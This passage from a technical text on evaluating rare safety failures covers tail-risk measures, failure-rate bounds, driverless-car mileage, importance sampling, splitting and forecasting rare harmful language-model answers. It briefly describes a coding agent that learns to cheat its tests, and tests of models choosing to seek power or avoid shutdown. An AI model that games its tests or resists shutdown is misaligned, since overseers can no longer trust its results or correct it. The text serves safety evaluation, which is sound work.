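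*SafeExplorer* (2026) compares six methods by the IQM of how often a simulated robot falls during training. If most of a method's falls occurred in two of its ten runs, the IQM would leave out those two runs. The paper on reward hacking uses nine seeds. With that many, the IQM drops the two lowest returns, which might include the worst case of reward hacking.

The probability of improvement ignores the size of each difference. Suppose a second method produces ten agents that all have a violation rate of 0.5%. The first method's agent has the lower rate in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the first method has a 90% probability of improvement, even though its mean violation rate is six times as high. Ties can also hide a difference. If all ten of the second method's agents were free of violations, 90 of the 100 pairs would be ties, and the second method would have a 55% probability of improvement, which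 looks like hardly any difference.

The performance profile carries over better to costs because it discards no data. Its height at the limit is the share of episodes that exceed the limit, and its height at zero is the share with any cost. But a share of 1% is almost invisible on a linear axis, so evaluators should use a logarithmic vertical axis or state the share in the text. Beyond the largest observed cost, the bootstrap band around the curve has zero width, so evaluators should replace it with an exact bound.

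The optimality gap is also useful if the evaluator reverses it to measure the average excess above a limit. If a laboratory allows a violation rate of 5%, the ten agents pass on average, since their mean is 3%. But their average excess over the limit is 2.5 percentage points, all of it due to one agent. The nine safe agents don't offset this because any rate below the limit counts as zero excess.

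### Averages that pass the limit

Average costs can hide rare, high-cost episodes in the same way. If 120 of an agent's 128 test episodes have a cost of 0 and the other eight have a cost of 300, the average is 18.75. That is below the *CRAX* limit of 25, even though about 6% of the episodes have a cost twelve times the limit.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. The evaluator chooses a share α, such as the worst 10%, and calculates

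CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of the episodes does not exceed. In practice, the evaluator sorts the costs and averages the largest ones. For the 128 episodes, the worst 10% consists of the eight expensive episodes and about five free ones, which gives a CVaR of 187.5. Some papers call this the 90% level instead of the 10% level.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. On the PointGoal1 task, agents trained with the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but their worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost.

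The mean and the CVaR can also rank algorithms differently. On the same task, agents trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 47, more than twice CPO's, but their worst episodes averaged 110, which was lower than CPO's. Their costs were spread over many more episodes. CPO looks safer by mean cost and TRPO-Lagrangian by CVaR, so the choice depends on whether the developer worries more about frequent moderate costs or occasional large ones.

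For every algorithm on all three tasks, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these results come from only three training runs per algorithm, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter training, including methods that penalise the CVaR itself. On navigation tasks with many hazards, the agents stopped earning reward before their worst episodes became safe. On two tasks where a simulated body must run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods made the worst episodes safe while still earning reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when an agent can reliably complete episodes that are both safe and productive.

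### Measures that keep the tail, and their price

The two examples show which summaries retain rare failures.

| Summary | Ten agents, violation rate | 128 episodes, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 3% | 18.75 |
| Share above zero | 10% of agents | 6.25% of episodes |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 30% | 187.5 |
| Worst value | 30% | 300 |

The share of episodes with a violation is the easiest of these measures to interpret, and evaluators can put an exact bound on it, but it does not measure how severe the violations are.

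The largest violation shows how bad an episode can get, but it tends to grow with the length of the test. If an agent crashes badly in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 100 episodes has a 10% chance of including such a crash, and one of 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance. A developer who tests more thoroughly will tend to report a worse figure for the same agent, so largest violations are comparable only between tests of the same length. They also aren't upper limits, because the next episode may be worse.

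The worst agent's observed violation rate has the same problem when there are more agents, and chance also biases it upward. Suppose ten agents each complete 100 episodes and all have a true violation rate of 2%. The highest observed rate will average more than 4%, although no agent is worse than the others. An evaluator who finds an agent with a high rate should test it again on new episodes to check whether it is really worse.

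CVaR is less sensitive to a single episode than the largest violation is, but at the 99% level it uses only the worst 1% of episodes. In the earlier example, the agent's cost is 1,000 in 0.5% of episodes and zero in the others, so the true average over the worst 1% is 500. With 100 episodes, the estimate is just the largest observed cost, which is zero 61% of the time and 1,000 otherwise. With 10,000 episodes, the estimate is usually between 430 and 570.

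CVaR adds little when each episode's outcome is only yes or no. If 3% of episodes contain a violation, then 30% of the worst tenth do, which is the same information. At any violation rate of 10% or more, the CVaR of the worst tenth is 100%. CVaR is useful for graded outcomes, such as the cost of an episode or the violation rates of different agents.

Severity-weighted risk combines frequency and harm by averaging the severity the evaluator assigns to each episode, with zero for a clean one. Suppose a leaked address has a severity of 1 and a deleted customer database a severity of 1,000. An account agent that leaks an address in 2% of conversations then has the same risk, 0.02, as one that deletes a database in two conversations out of 100,000. The severities are a judgement, and a developer who chose 10,000 for the database would rate the second agent ten times as risky as the first. The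 second agent's risk is also much harder to measure, because a test of 10,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of containing no deletions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

Chan and colleagues proposed measures of reliability for reinforcement learning that distinguish dispersion from risk. Dispersion is the typical spread of results, measured by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Risk is how bad the worst results are, measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the results below a chosen percentile. They measure both over time within a training run, across training runs, and across episodes of a fixed agent. For risk over time, they measure sudden drops from one evaluation to the next and the total drop from the best performance so far, because an agent that keeps learning in the real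 world can forget safe behaviour.

Only the risk measures apply directly to rare failures. The interquartile range of the ten agents is 0, as it would be if they were identical, and Chan and colleagues note that this measure cuts off the tails. Their measure of risk across runs, applied to the worst tenth, would give 30%, the violation rate of the worst agent. They also convert results on different tasks to ranks before averaging, which helps compare algorithms but can't show whether any of them meets a safety limit.

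Chan and colleagues trained control algorithms 30 times on each task and found that SAC and TD3 had the highest median performance during training but did relatively poorly on the reliability measures for a fixed agent. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) used several of these measures to study how the choice of reward affects agents that defend computer networks.

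*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an audit of published practice, found worst-case evaluation concentrated in a few groups of researchers. It found none among papers on training language models with human feedback or on the inner workings of neural networks.

### Reporting typical and worst results together

Robust averages such as the IQM are the right choice for measuring how well an agent usually performs. On a benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond. That one game adds about 0.9 to each algorithm's mean score, almost as much as playing every game at human level would. The IQM removes this distortion and needs fewer training runs than the median to detect a real improvement. Jordan and colleagues still prefer the mean, because a researcher who wants an algorithm to work reliably on every problem needs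 a measure that includes the worst results.

A safety report can use robust averages for performance and other measures for safety. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, provide a good model. They trained each of eight methods with ten seeds and tested every agent for 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated drone flies a vertical loop that would take it above a ceiling at three metres, so it has to follow the path as closely as it can while staying below the ceiling. They report the IQM of the tracking error, and for safety they give the overall share of safe episodes, the lowest share for any seed, and the largest violation. These are the results for four of the methods:

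| Method | Position error, IQM (m) | Safe episodes | Safe episodes per seed, IQM | Safe episodes, worst seed | Largest violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 10.62 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% | 2.41 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.94 | 58.6% | 64.3% | 0% | 1.79 |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.14 | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 0.004 |
| PS2-RL | 0.59 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

CPO and SAC-Lagrangian are designed to keep the expected cost within a limit. A third method subtracts a large penalty from the reward whenever a violation occurs. PS2-RL, the method Yun and colleagues propose, corrects each action so that the drone can always return to a safe state.

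CPO was safe in 70% of all episodes, but its IQM across seeds suggests that a typical agent is safe in 83.3%. At least one of the ten agents went above the ceiling in every one of its episodes, and a developer who trained only once could have ended up with such an agent. The IQM can also understate safety. In another task, where a simulated vehicle had to stay in its lane, SAC-Lagrangian was safe in 30% of all episodes but had an IQM of only 16.7%, because the IQM dropped its safest agents. When most agents are safe, as they would be with any method a developer would consider using, the IQM usually overstates safety.

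The high-penalty agents show why a report should include the size of violations. Their IQM rounds to 100% even though some episodes were unsafe. But the largest violation was only four millimetres, which might be harmless for a drone under a ceiling. In the lane-keeping task, the largest violation per episode averaged four millimetres for a method called MPS, but the largest overall was 67 centimetres. Reporting only the average would have made MPS's violations look negligible.

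CPO's lane-keeping results should be summarised with both a typical and a worst-case figure. The IQM of its sideways tracking error was 2.5 metres, while the mean was 4.8 metres because a few agents performed extremely badly. The IQM is fairer for comparing typical tracking. But any summary of CPO's safety should include the largest violation, which was 77 metres in a lane that extends 1.8 metres to either side of the centre.

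The tables still lack upper bounds on the violation rate for methods with no observed violations. The bootstrap interval for PS2-RL's safety runs from 100% to 100%, because resampling episodes without violations can never produce one. For one PS2-RL agent, 1,000 episodes without a violation support a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate. Yun and colleagues also prove that the method is safe if the drone's dynamics match their model, so PS2-RL's safety claim does not depend on the test alone. MPS also had no violations in the drone task, but it was unsafe in 2.2% of the lane-keeping episodes.

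## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

A developer who has tested the account agent in 3,000 conversations without a violation can claim, with 95% confidence, that its violation rate is at most 0.1%. If the agent then handles a million customer conversations, that bound still allows about 1,000 violations. To lower that number to one, the developer would need about three million test conversations without a violation, three times as many as the agent will have with customers. Any method that establishes such a low rate with fewer test conversations needs an additional assumption, such as where the agent is likely to fail.

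### Limits of direct testing

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. To support this limit with 95% confidence, one machine would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 machines in parallel would reduce this to about 342 years.

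Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior over failure rates, then observes a system run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another s hours without one is t/(t + s), which is 50% when s equals t and 9% when s is ten times t. By the same reasoning, if the account agent has completed 3,000 conversations without a violation, it has about a 0.3% chance of completing a million more without one.

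Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula for clean tests to driverless cars. In 2013, traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as an episode, the number of miles without a death that would support the same limit at 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to complete the test. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

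Stronger claims need far more driving. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the evaluator has to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars actually cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the developer needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they are safer. Less severe outcomes are much easier to test because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough.

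### The record of a driverless fleet

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

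| Outcome | Driverless cars, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the exact 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that the fleet has had fewer serious crashes than human drivers on those streets. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

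The total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not support the claim about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if nobody dies during the test, and Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries. The company says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The national death rate is also a poor standard for taxis on city streets, because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

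The claims that the data do support apply to a limited range of driving conditions. Waymo's comparison includes only surface streets in cities with no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The 271.3 million miles also combine many software releases. Waymo argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for each, but the pooled rate describes the fleet's history rather than the software now on the road. If the newest release had driven 20 million miles without a serious crash, its upper bound would be 0.15 per million miles, not far below the human rate of 0.21.

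Most of this evidence also came after the release decisions it might have informed. The company approves each release using other evidence, such as simulations and engineering reviews, and later checks those judgements against the crash record. In one such simulation, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

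Each episode of a simulation like this provides more information than an episode of ordinary driving because every episode is dangerous. The resulting 82% is not a crash rate per mile. To calculate that rate, an evaluator has to know how often each dangerous situation occurs in ordinary traffic.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way of testing mostly in dangerous scenarios and still estimating the violation rate in ordinary use. The evaluator draws scenarios from a test distribution q instead of the stated population p, and gives each violation a weight that corrects for the difference:

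P̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the scenario of episode i, and cᵢ is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ compares how likely the scenario is in the population with how likely it is in the test.

Suppose a simulated car meets wet roads in 1% of episodes. It crashes in 1% of the episodes on wet roads and never on dry ones, so its crash rate is 0.01%. An ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would contain one crash on average. If the evaluator puts half the episodes on wet roads, the test will contain about 50 crashes. Wet roads are 50 times as common in this test as in the population, so each crash gets a weight of 0.02. The weighted crashes add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives about 0.01%, the correct rate. An ordinary test would need 500,000 episodes to produce about 50 crashes and the same precision.

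The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate, if the test distribution gives some probability to every scenario in which a violation can occur. If the evaluator never tests dry roads, the estimate leaves out crashes on dry roads, however many episodes the test has.

Testing them too rarely is nearly as bad. Suppose the car also crashes in 0.03% of episodes on dry roads, perhaps because low sun blinds its camera. The true crash rate is then about 0.04%. An evaluator who suspects only wet roads might run 9,900 episodes on wet roads and 100 on dry ones. In 97% of such tests, no dry episode contains a crash. The evaluator then sees about 99 crashes, all on wet roads, and calculates a rate of 0.01% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.008% to 0.012%. The interval is narrow because it is based on many crashes, but the true rate is about four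 times the estimate.

In the other 3% of tests, one crash on a dry road gets a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 1%, which is 25 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, so the method is unbiased. The variance over many repetitions is enormous, but an evaluator who runs the test once will usually calculate a small variance. An estimate that is nearly always too low is of little use for a safety claim, even if it is correct on average.

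Evaluators can limit this risk by drawing at least half of the test scenarios from the ordinary population. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single surprising crash cannot dominate the result. A clean test also supports a valid upper bound, because the violation rate in the population is at most twice the rate in the test distribution. The evaluator calculates the exact bound for n clean episodes and doubles it. This safeguard reduces the gain, and in the example 5,000 dry episodes would still have a 22% chance of containing no crash.

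### Splitting

Importance sampling changes which scenarios the agent meets. Splitting, which statisticians also use in a form called subset simulation, leaves the scenarios alone and divides the path to a failure into steps that are each fairly likely. For a simulated car, the evaluator might track the smallest gap to another vehicle and set levels at, say, 20 metres, 10 metres and so on down to contact. The probability of a crash is then a product:

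P(crash) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

where p₁ is the probability of reaching the first level and each later factor is the probability of reaching the next level from the one before.

In the first stage, the evaluator runs ordinary episodes and saves the simulator's complete state whenever the gap falls to the first level. In the second stage, the evaluator copies each saved state several times, continues every copy with new random numbers, and records the share that reach the second level. Repeating this until some copies crash gives an estimate for every factor, and multiplying the estimates gives the crash rate.

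If a crash happens once in a million episodes and splitting divides the path to it into six stages, each with a probability of 10%, then 1,000 attempts per stage would estimate the crash rate with a standard error of about 23% of the rate. An ordinary test would need 18.5 million episodes for the same precision. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of splitting because it treats the attempts within a stage as independent, although about ten copies share each saved state, so the attempts are clustered.

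The levels have to measure progress towards the failure. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one episode in 100,000 and always causes a crash, while ordinary close encounters cause a crash in one episode in a million. The true crash rate is 11 in a million. The first stage's 1,000 episodes have only a 1% chance of including the sensor fault, and if they don't, none of the copies made from them will include it either. Every later stage then covers only close encounters, and the final estimate is about one in a million. Repeating the procedure will usually give a similar answer, which makes the estimate look stable. Like importance sampling, splitting with levels fixed in advance gives estimates that are correct on average but usually too low when it misses a route to failure.

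It also needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and enough randomness after each restart for the copies to take different paths. This rules out most tests on physical robots. For the account agent, a developer could save a conversation together with the state of its tools and generate new continuations. It is harder to design a score that measures how close a polite conversation about a refund has come to the agent deleting a database.

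### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Importance sampling requires a good guess about where the agent fails, but a well-trained agent provides few failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) was an early application of importance sampling to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The team took its examples from earlier in the same training run, when the agent was weaker and failed more often, and trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the scenario and the stage of training. The training run had already recorded the scenarios and outcomes, so the predictor needed no extra episodes.

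To find a failure, they drew many scenarios from the ordinary population, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew scenarios from the same population but kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability f(x). They then weighted each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x). The square root gives the lowest variance if the predictions are correct. A scenario that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure gets ten times as many tests relative to how often it occurs. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as f(x) is never zero where the agent can fail.

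Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The search results are medians over five agents. The estimation results are the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true failure rate.

| Task and method | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
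| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimating the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes |
| Estimating the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 episodes | 15,000 episodes |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

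The gain is much smaller for estimation because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of scenario in which the agent fails. Even so, a conventional test might reveal little about the humanoid agent. The developers trained it for just under 300,000 episodes, and a random test of the same length would have more than a 5% chance of finding no failures. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor helped select a version that was more than three times as reliable.

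A simpler search replays the scenarios in which the agent failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but for one of the humanoid agents it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those scenarios, though it still failed on others.

The predictor works only if weaker versions of the agent fail in similar scenarios to the final version. It has to rank scenarios by how dangerous they are, but it doesn't have to estimate how often the final agent fails. The assumption held well enough in these two tasks, where Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against reference rates from 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. An evaluator who uses the method because running that many episodes is impractical can't make this check.

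The assumption is plausible for falls and collisions, since a sharp bend is hard for a beginner and remains the hardest part of the track for an expert. It is much less plausible for failures that require a skill. If a coding agent learns to cheat its tests only late in training, its earlier versions never cheated, so a predictor trained on them would direct the safety test toward other situations. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running an ordinary random test and using its result if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as the random test alone, but it does not help when the failures are too rare for the random test to find and of a kind absent from the predictor's training data.

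They did not compare their method with splitting because splitting needs a score for how close an episode came to failure, and their records showed only whether the agent had failed. Later research on language models obtained such a score from the model's output probabilities.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of answering it on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but elicitation probabilities can show that one refused query was a thousand times more likely than another to produce the behaviour.

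The earlier work they describe as most similar, by Wu and Hilton (2024), predicted how often a model would produce one specific token (a word or part of a word) on artificial prompts. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast broader kinds of behaviour, and at a scale much larger than the test. If a developer tests m queries and users will later send n, the riskiest of the n queries will probably be worse than anything in the test. Their method estimates how much worse:

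1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score expected for the riskiest of n queries, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

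The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions increasingly resembles that of a Gumbel distribution, where ln S falls linearly as the score rises.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one of one in a million. From the tenth riskiest to the riskiest, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest query falls by another third each time the number of queries increases tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%. For the riskiest of 100,000 it should be about 1.7%, so a model that looked safe in the test would give a harmful answer to that query about once in 60 attempts.

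In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 86% of the time.

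Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the test queries instead of only the riskiest ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The direction of the errors matters more for safety, because a forecast that is too low would falsely reassure a developer. The Gumbel method underestimated the largest elicitation probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal model did so 72% of the time. The log-normal model fits the ordinary queries that make up most of the data, and these can be a poor guide to the few dangerous ones. Even the Gumbel method gives only a best guess, so a developer who treated its forecast as an upper bound would be wrong about a third of the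 time, whereas a 95% bound allows errors only 5% of the time.

The riskiest single query is also not the whole risk. If users send each of n queries once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

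Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes one pass through the model to calculate. Real harmful answers can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained useful information. The riskiest queries again often followed the expected line, and 75% of the time the method correctly predicted whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

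The forecast still requires many samples, however. A hundred answers to each of 900 queries make 90,000 answers, as many as a direct test with one answer to each of 90,000 queries. Unlike a direct test, the forecast also estimates how reliably the worst query produces a harmful answer, but it saves little sampling if the developer only wants to know whether a harmful answer will occur. For the account agent, every sample would be a whole conversation with tool calls.

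Jones and colleagues also tested for harmful choices that no user had asked for. They gave a model up to 100,000 system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), along with multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their method's estimates of the largest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in more open situations.

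All the forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. A developer can approximate this by sampling from past use, but users may find new uses for the model, and an attacker can adapt to its refusals. The line also depends on only ten queries, so another test set could give a different slope. If one query in 50,000 works by an entirely different trick, a test of 900 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores will give no sign of it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, because they needed to measure the true values for comparison. They expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but no one can yet check that directly.

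### Prior evidence and failure-free operation

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except the miles it has driven. A developer normally has other reasons to believe that an agent is safe, such as its design, simulation results, or the record of similar systems. Bayesian methods can combine this prior evidence with the result of a test with no violations. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible violation rate, and few people could justify all of those probabilities.

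Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In one version, the evaluator states only a probability θ, before the test, that the violation rate is at most some low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that is consistent with this statement. If the claim is that the rate is at most b, where b is higher than ε, the probability of the claim after n clean episodes is at least

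θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

The least favourable prior puts all of the probability θ at ε, the acceptable rate at which a clean test is least likely. It puts the remaining probability just above the limit b, because a clean test provides the weakest evidence against unacceptable rates when they are close to b.

For driverless cars, let b be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. The number of miles without a death that would make the claim at least 95% probable depends on θ:

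| Confidence before driving that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles falls to less than a third for a developer who starts out 90% confident, and almost doubles for a sceptic who starts at 10%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list about system safety, defends taking prior confidence into account, as its writer and colleagues had done when they revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem. The post argues that this approach is more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that support some confidence before it drives. It also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

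That dependence is the main objection to the method. The prior statement in the table concerns a death rate ten times lower than the claim, so it is harder to test than the claim itself. Testing it directly would take about 2.7 billion miles without a death. A weaker belief doesn't solve the problem. If the developer is 90% confident only that the cars match the human rate, then ε equals b, the two powers in the formula cancel, and the probability stays at 90% after any number of clean miles. This happens because the least favourable prior puts all its weight immediately on either side of the limit, where a clean record gives no evidence about which side the true rate is on.

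The conservative method at least reduces the argument to one number that others can examine. Evidence for that number has to come from outside the test. For the drone that Yun and colleagues studied, it could come from their safety proof and from measurements of how well the real drone matches the model in the proof. The account agent has no such proof, so an evaluator asked to accept 90% prior confidence in it would need to see where that figure came from before agreeing to fewer test conversations.

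## Perturbations, random and worst-case

After release, an agent encounters situations that its test did not contain. A distance sensor gets dirty, a supplier renames a field in the customer database, or customers phrase their requests in unexpected ways. In a perturbation test, the evaluator makes such changes on purpose and counts violations again. If the navigation agent enters a hazard in 1% of ordinary episodes but in 20% of episodes with slightly noisy sensors, the ordinary rate is a poor guide to how often a robot will enter hazards as its sensors age.

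### What to fix before the test

Before the test, the evaluator has to fix the family of changes, their distribution, and the kind of claim the test should support.

The family of perturbations is the set of changes that the claim covers, such as an error of up to 5% on each distance reading, or any rewording that keeps the customer's request the same. The second family is hard to control when the rewording is automatic. Rabanser and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to reword tasks. One task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. A rewording could also drop a condition that the customer had set, and the evaluator would then wrongly mark the agent down for not meeting it.

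A claim about "5% sensor noise" is incomplete unless it also gives the noise distribution, which describes how often each error occurs. GS and colleagues added noise to the sensors of an agent that steers a simulated robot to goals among hazards. At a nominal size of 5%, the agent failed in 25% of episodes with uniform noise, which spreads errors evenly between two limits, and in 39% with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and includes occasional large errors.

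A safety claim can concern the average over the distribution, every condition on a list, or the worst change in the family. Suppose an agent commits a violation in every episode under one of 25 conditions and never under the other 24. If the conditions are equally common, its average violation rate is 4%, which meets a 5% limit. But its worst-case rate is 100%, so it fails a claim that the limit holds under every condition. The average is a reasonable target for dirt and wear. If a customer might run the robot permanently under any one of the conditions, the claim has to cover each of them. The worst case matters when somebody gains from making the agent fail.

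### Random changes

Suppose the evaluator draws K changes independently from the stated distribution and none of them breaks the agent. If a share s of all changes would break it, the chance of this result is (1 − s)ᴷ. As with clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on s is

s ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Changes tested, none of which broke the agent | 95% upper bound on the share that would |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
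| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that handles five rewordings of a task correctly might still fail on nearly half of all rewordings of that task. This upper bound requires the five to be drawn independently. They are not independent if a language model writes them all in one answer, because each depends on the ones before it.

The formula treats a change as something that either breaks the agent or does not. In practice, a change may only raise the violation rate, say to 10%, and a single episode would usually miss that. If a harmful change raises the rate to at least r, then E episodes reveal it with a probability of at least d = 1 − (1 − r)ᴱ, and the bound becomes

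s ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) / d

With 59 changes, five episodes per change and r = 10%, d is 41%, so up to 12% of changes might be harmful. With 22 episodes per change, the bound falls to 5.5%. An evaluator who only needs the average violation rate over all changes should run one episode on each of many changes, for the same reason that new scenarios are better than repeats.

### The price of a joint claim

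Engineers often test a grid of conditions. For example, five levels of sensor noise combined with five levels of actuator noise (errors in carrying out the chosen movement) give 25 cells. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate in one cell is below 5% takes 59 episodes, provided no violations occur.

If the evaluator wants to state which of the 25 cells are safe, every cell is another opportunity for error. An agent with a violation rate of just over 5% in all of them would have about a 70% chance of wrongly passing in at least one cell after 59 episodes in each. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the cells, which leaves 0.2% for each:

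n ≥ ln(0.05/25) / ln(0.95) = 121.2

Each cell then needs 122 clean episodes, and all the resulting statements hold together with 95% confidence.

The correction is unnecessary if the evaluator commits in advance to a single verdict, under which the agent passes only if every cell does. If any cell has a violation rate above 5%, that cell has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 clean episodes, so the agent has less than a 5% chance of passing. But if one cell fails, the evaluator can make no claim. Making a claim about only the other 24 cells would be a different procedure, and it would need the correction.

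| Claim about 25 cells (5% limit, no violations) | Episodes per cell | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all cells | cell drawn at random each time | 59 |
| Every cell, as a single verdict | 59 | 1,475 |
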